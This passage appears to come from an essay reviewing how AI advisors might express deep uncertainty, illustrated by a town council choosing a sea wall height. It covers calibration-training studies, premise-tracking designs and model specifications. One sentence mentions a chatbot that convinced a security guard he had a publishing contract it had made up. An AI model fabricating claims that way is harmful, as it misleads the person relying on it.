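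A researcher could test whether councils understand an AI advisor's message about uncertainty by giving them the same sea wall problem and varying only the reason for the uncertainty. Some councils would read that the county engineer has the missing figure, and others that nobody can supply it before the wall must be built. If the message works, the first group should call the engineer, and the second should choose a wall that they can raise later. The usual measure of discrimination would not suit this test, because there is no right answer to accept or reject.

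## Proposed ways for AI advisors to convey deep uncertainty

Until someone runs such a test, developers have to rely partly on proposals. Some researchers have trained models to express doubt differently and measured the results, while others have only described a design or argued for a principle. An untested design can expose a fault in current advice, but it isn't evidence that a council using it would choose a better wall. Even the training experiments measured only what the models wrote and didn't test how readers used it.

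### Training models to admit when their answers vary

If someone asks a model the same question ten times, it may name several different film directors and sound sure of each one. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained three fairly small models to put this variation into words. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, produces hedged training examples in five steps:

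1. Have the model answer a question.
2. Split the answer into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this step in their experiment, because almost every answer contained only one claim.)
3. Compare each claim with the model's other answers to the same question. The share that don't contradict it is the model's confidence.
4. Look up a hedge for that confidence in a table based on how people use probability words.
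5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge in it.

The table gives "impossible" for a confidence of 10 percent or less, "possible" for 40 to 55 percent, "likely" for 55 to 70 percent and "certain" for more than 90 percent. The researchers hedged ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and trained the model on the results. The method checks a model only against itself, so they didn't need the right answers.

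GPT-5 then rated how certain each of the tuned models' answers sounded and how often the same model's other answers contradicted it. A score of 1 means that the hedging always matches the model's consistency, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
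| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

The choice of hedges is less successful. The tuned model called 54 percent of its own answers "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A reader will take this as a denial, but the low confidence meant only that the model kept naming different people. "I don't know who directed it" would have been clearer.

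### Ignorance that every sample shares

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it can't detect a mistake that appears in every answer. If an outdated document in the training data led a model to put the height of the town's present wall at 3 metres, all ten answers would give that wrong height, and the method would add "certain". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned model can still be confidently wrong.

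Sampling also reveals little about disagreement among scientists. If a model has learned to average the ice models, it may answer "8.5 percent" every time and call the figure certain. If it instead answers "2 percent" five times and "15 percent" five times, each answer agrees with four of the other nine, which gives a confidence of 44 percent, or "possible" in the table. A council that asked once might then be told "It is possible that the chance is 2 percent" and never learn about the 15 percent estimate.

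Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, checked a model against the right answers instead. The model answered factual questions and stated its confidence, *p*, between 0 and 1. It earned 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and lost *p*² for a wrong one, and training made the kinds of answers that earned more become more common. If the model's real chance of being right is *c*, its average reward is:

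*c*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *c*)*p*² = 2*cp* − *p*²

The model earns the most on average when the probability it states, *p*, equals its real chance of being correct, *c*. If that chance is 70 percent, the model earns an average of 0.49 by stating 70 percent and 0.40 by stating 100 percent.

Accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 38 percentage points to 5. On the squared score that Friedman used for officials, the model improved from 0.504 to 0.166, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering "50 percent".

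In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to write a marker whenever it became unsure partway through its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and none with it. The marker therefore raises the expected score when the model's chance of being right is below about 57 percent.

After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent across six sets of questions. Accuracy also rose, from 18 to 29 percent, but much of this gain may be due to formatting. The researchers graded only the final answer line, which the untrained model left out 41 percent of the time and the trained model almost never did. Assuming they counted responses without that line as wrong, both models were right in about 3 of every 10 responses that included it.

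A marker can prompt a system to look something up before it answers. That would help with the height of the current wall but not with the collapse of ice cliffs.

Training on questions with known answers can correct mistakes a model makes every time, which sampling can't do. But there are no known answers about 2100 to train on. Neither method teaches a model to distinguish questions it can't answer from questions nobody can answer, because somebody knew the answer to every training question.

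### Recording what a decision depends on

A fluent recommendation can hide the assumptions behind it. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes that an AI advisor record these assumptions and block a decision while any assumption it depends on is in doubt.

Each premise would have a status of draft, contested, committed or rejected. It would become committed only when the evidence met a standard the human expert had set. Separate software, not the language model, would enforce the block, and the expert could override it if the system logged the risk. The advisor would show the expert the doubtful premise, the evidence against it, what would change if the premise were false, and one or two ways forward. To avoid wasting time, it would raise only doubts that could change the decision.

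Jain illustrates the design with a hypothetical physics teacher whose student scores 85 percent on drills. The teacher plans to move on, assuming that a high score shows understanding, but the student can't explain why forces are equal and opposite. The assistant marks that assumption as contested and suggests asking the student to explain the law and apply it to a new problem. Jain predicts that teams using such a system would reach equally good decisions sooner and accept bad advice less often, but reports no trial of this prediction.

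The low wall depends on the premise that the chance of severe rise is below 10 percent. Model B contradicts this, so the system would block the low wall. It would also block the high wall, which depends on the opposite premise. If nobody can settle the question before the town has to build, blocking both walls would leave the coast exposed. A council that always has to override the system will also soon ignore it.

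The design is more useful if a block prompts the council to look for an option, such as the extendable wall, that doesn't depend on the contested premise.

### Involving the people who will use the advice

Pei and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to turn descriptions of planning problems into working models, also designed their method to bring out different points of view. Researchers and residents would check the AI's work at each of four steps, and the AI would suggest perspectives and influences they had overlooked. In the council's case, it might ask how a higher wall would affect hoteliers if it blocked the view of the sea.

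Both test problems were hypothetical, and the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the method would work with a group of residents who disagree. Pei and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 76 students used language models to help build conceptual models. The students found the AI quick and creative, but sometimes inaccurate and sensitive to how they phrased their requests.

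Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that professions should decide together how AI systems express uncertainty. Some professional doubts arise because people can reasonably interpret the same situation in different ways, not because facts are missing. For example, a doctor may wonder whether a patient's frequent visits and vague complaints point to abuse at home, and whether to ask. The researchers suggest that an AI could recommend giving the patient more time to talk, instead of attaching a percentage to the suspicion. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would work out such wording together and revise it with experience. The proposal is a research agenda, and no one has tested such a system.

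The idea suits disputes about values, such as what the beach is worth, which better probability estimates can't settle. But readers often misunderstood the uncertainty language that the IPCC and the intelligence agencies wrote for themselves, so a profession that writes its own should test it on readers, including people outside the profession.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models imitate human speech and adapt their wording to each user. But the paper's own review of human speech gives reasons for caution. People hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, partly out of politeness, and an advisor shouldn't soften a flood warning just because the listener is a mayor. Readers also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two are equally common. Adapting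 the wording to each reader might correct for such habits in a private conversation, but council members usually have to discuss the same document.

### The objection that advice makes the future look settled

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that even calibrated advice can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty. Under radical uncertainty, people can't fully judge a future in advance, because living through it may change what they value. For example, an accurate estimate of a student's chance of finding work as a programmer can't show whether the career will seem worthwhile to them ten years later. Ji worries that a ranking or a score makes one path look like the obvious choice before the person has worked out what they want.

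Ji therefore asks AI systems to state what they cannot know, which values their recommendations assume, and which alternatives those recommendations make harder to see. Ji also wants institutions to record these assumptions and give people chances to revisit the decision. The argument is philosophical, and Ji gives no data on whether such statements would help. In one of Ji's opening examples, a chatbot convinced a security guard that he had a publishing contract. This example is weak support for the argument because the chatbot had made the contract up.

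The objection would matter most if the town were considering moving inland, because residents couldn't learn from an estimate of flood damage what their community would be like after the move, or whether they would come to prefer it. The objection matters less when choosing the height of a wall, since almost everyone agrees that flooded homes are bad, and Ji accepts that predictions are useful for ordinary decisions. But the council's break-even point depends on a figure of 200 million in damage, and an advisor should say who decided what to count in it.

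### What developers ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) told its models to be open about their knowledge and confidence, and not to mislead people by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. An advisor that knew about the 2 and 15 percent estimates but reported only 8.5 percent would struggle to meet that standard. However, a company that built a planning tool on the model could override this rule with an explicit instruction.

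OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

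According to passages of OpenAI's Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Giving the council a break-even point and letting it choose fits this guidance. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Advice on deep uncertainty is one such case, because "I'm not sure" can be truthful and still leave the council with nothing to act on.

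Published rules state how a developer wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against developers' rules, using other language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution, the published rules for its Claude models. That average covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how well the model expressed uncertainty. Anthropic has since replaced both the model and the constitution.

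### Five ways to advise the council

An AI advisor could report the sea wall estimates in at least five ways. The shortest is a single probability:

> There is an 8.5 percent chance of severe sea-level rise by 2100.

The council can compare this number with its break-even point, which it couldn't do with a word. The experiments by Friedman and colleagues give little reason to fear that numbers make officials reckless. But the council would build the low wall without learning that one model favours the high one. The phrase "there is" makes a rough average sound like an objective fact, and the council, like the people tested by Schneider and colleagues, will probably assume that the evidence is good. Ulmer and colleagues add that listeners treat round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact, so "8.5" suggests a precision that the estimate lacks, but rounding it to 10 would put it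 exactly on the break-even point.

An advisor could also imitate the IPCC:

> Severe sea-level rise by 2100 is unlikely (low confidence).

This wording tells the council that the evidence is weak, and experts who disagree about the number can all accept it. But the IPCC's guidance rules out giving a likelihood with low confidence, and even a councillor who knows the IPCC's scale can't tell from "unlikely" which wall to build. The median reader in the 2009 experiment took "unlikely" to mean a probability high enough to favour the high wall, while the landslide experiment suggests that the word might make the council less cautious. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, or how "low confidence" would change either.

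A range shows more of the disagreement:

> The chance of severe sea-level rise by 2100 is between 2 and 15 percent.

In the trust experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the source little or not at all, and this range shows the council that the evidence doesn't settle the choice between the fixed walls. Its main fault is that readers have to guess which values are most likely. They may also take 15 percent as an upper limit, when it is only the highest estimate the advisor included. Adding a best estimate, which Bayesians would insist on, would help with the guessing.

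The advisor might decide that any number would be misleading:

> Nobody knows how likely severe sea-level rise is, and nobody will know before you have to build the wall.

If the message is true, it could save the council from paying for studies that can't finish in time. But it leaves out two estimates the council could use and doesn't include a next step. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, vague admissions of uncertainty lowered trust more than ranges did. When an AI said "it's impossible to say for sure", people treated the phrase like any other strong hedge. The message also makes a confident claim about what science can discover in time, and a model's uncertainty about its own answer isn't enough to support that claim.

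The most complete message gives the competing estimates, the break-even point and a signpost:

> Two ice models give different chances of severe sea-level rise by 2100, 2 percent and 15 percent, and nobody can yet say which is right. If they deserve equal weight, the chance is 8.5 percent. If severe rise would cost the town 200 million, the high wall is better value than the low one only when the chance is above 10 percent. You could instead build a wall that you can raise later, and start raising it when the tide gauge shows 30 centimetres of rise. That plan fails if the sea then rises faster than you can raise the wall.

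Some evidence supports most parts of the proposal. Policymakers in Paris were more likely to move towards the climate models' figures when they could see every model's projection. Officials in New Zealand wanted to know what uncertainty meant for the action they had to take. A best estimate reduces the guessing people do when they are given only a range, and decision theory explains why the break-even point matters.

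Other findings count against it. Reports of disagreement among experts have tended to work less well than other admissions of uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them spot errors. The message also contains six figures, and a councillor may remember only one. If the advisor has overlooked a third ice model that gives 40 percent, the detail could make the omission harder to notice.

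None of the studies behind these findings tested the whole message, so the case for it is inferred from its parts. Jain's similar design, which also shows people the contested premise and what would change if it were false, is untested too. An advisor could shorten the message by putting the recommendation first and offering the details on request, as OpenAI suggested in 2025 for long accounts of side effects. The first line would then have to mention the tide gauge, because the council would waste the extra money it spent on an extendable wall if it forgot to watch the gauge.
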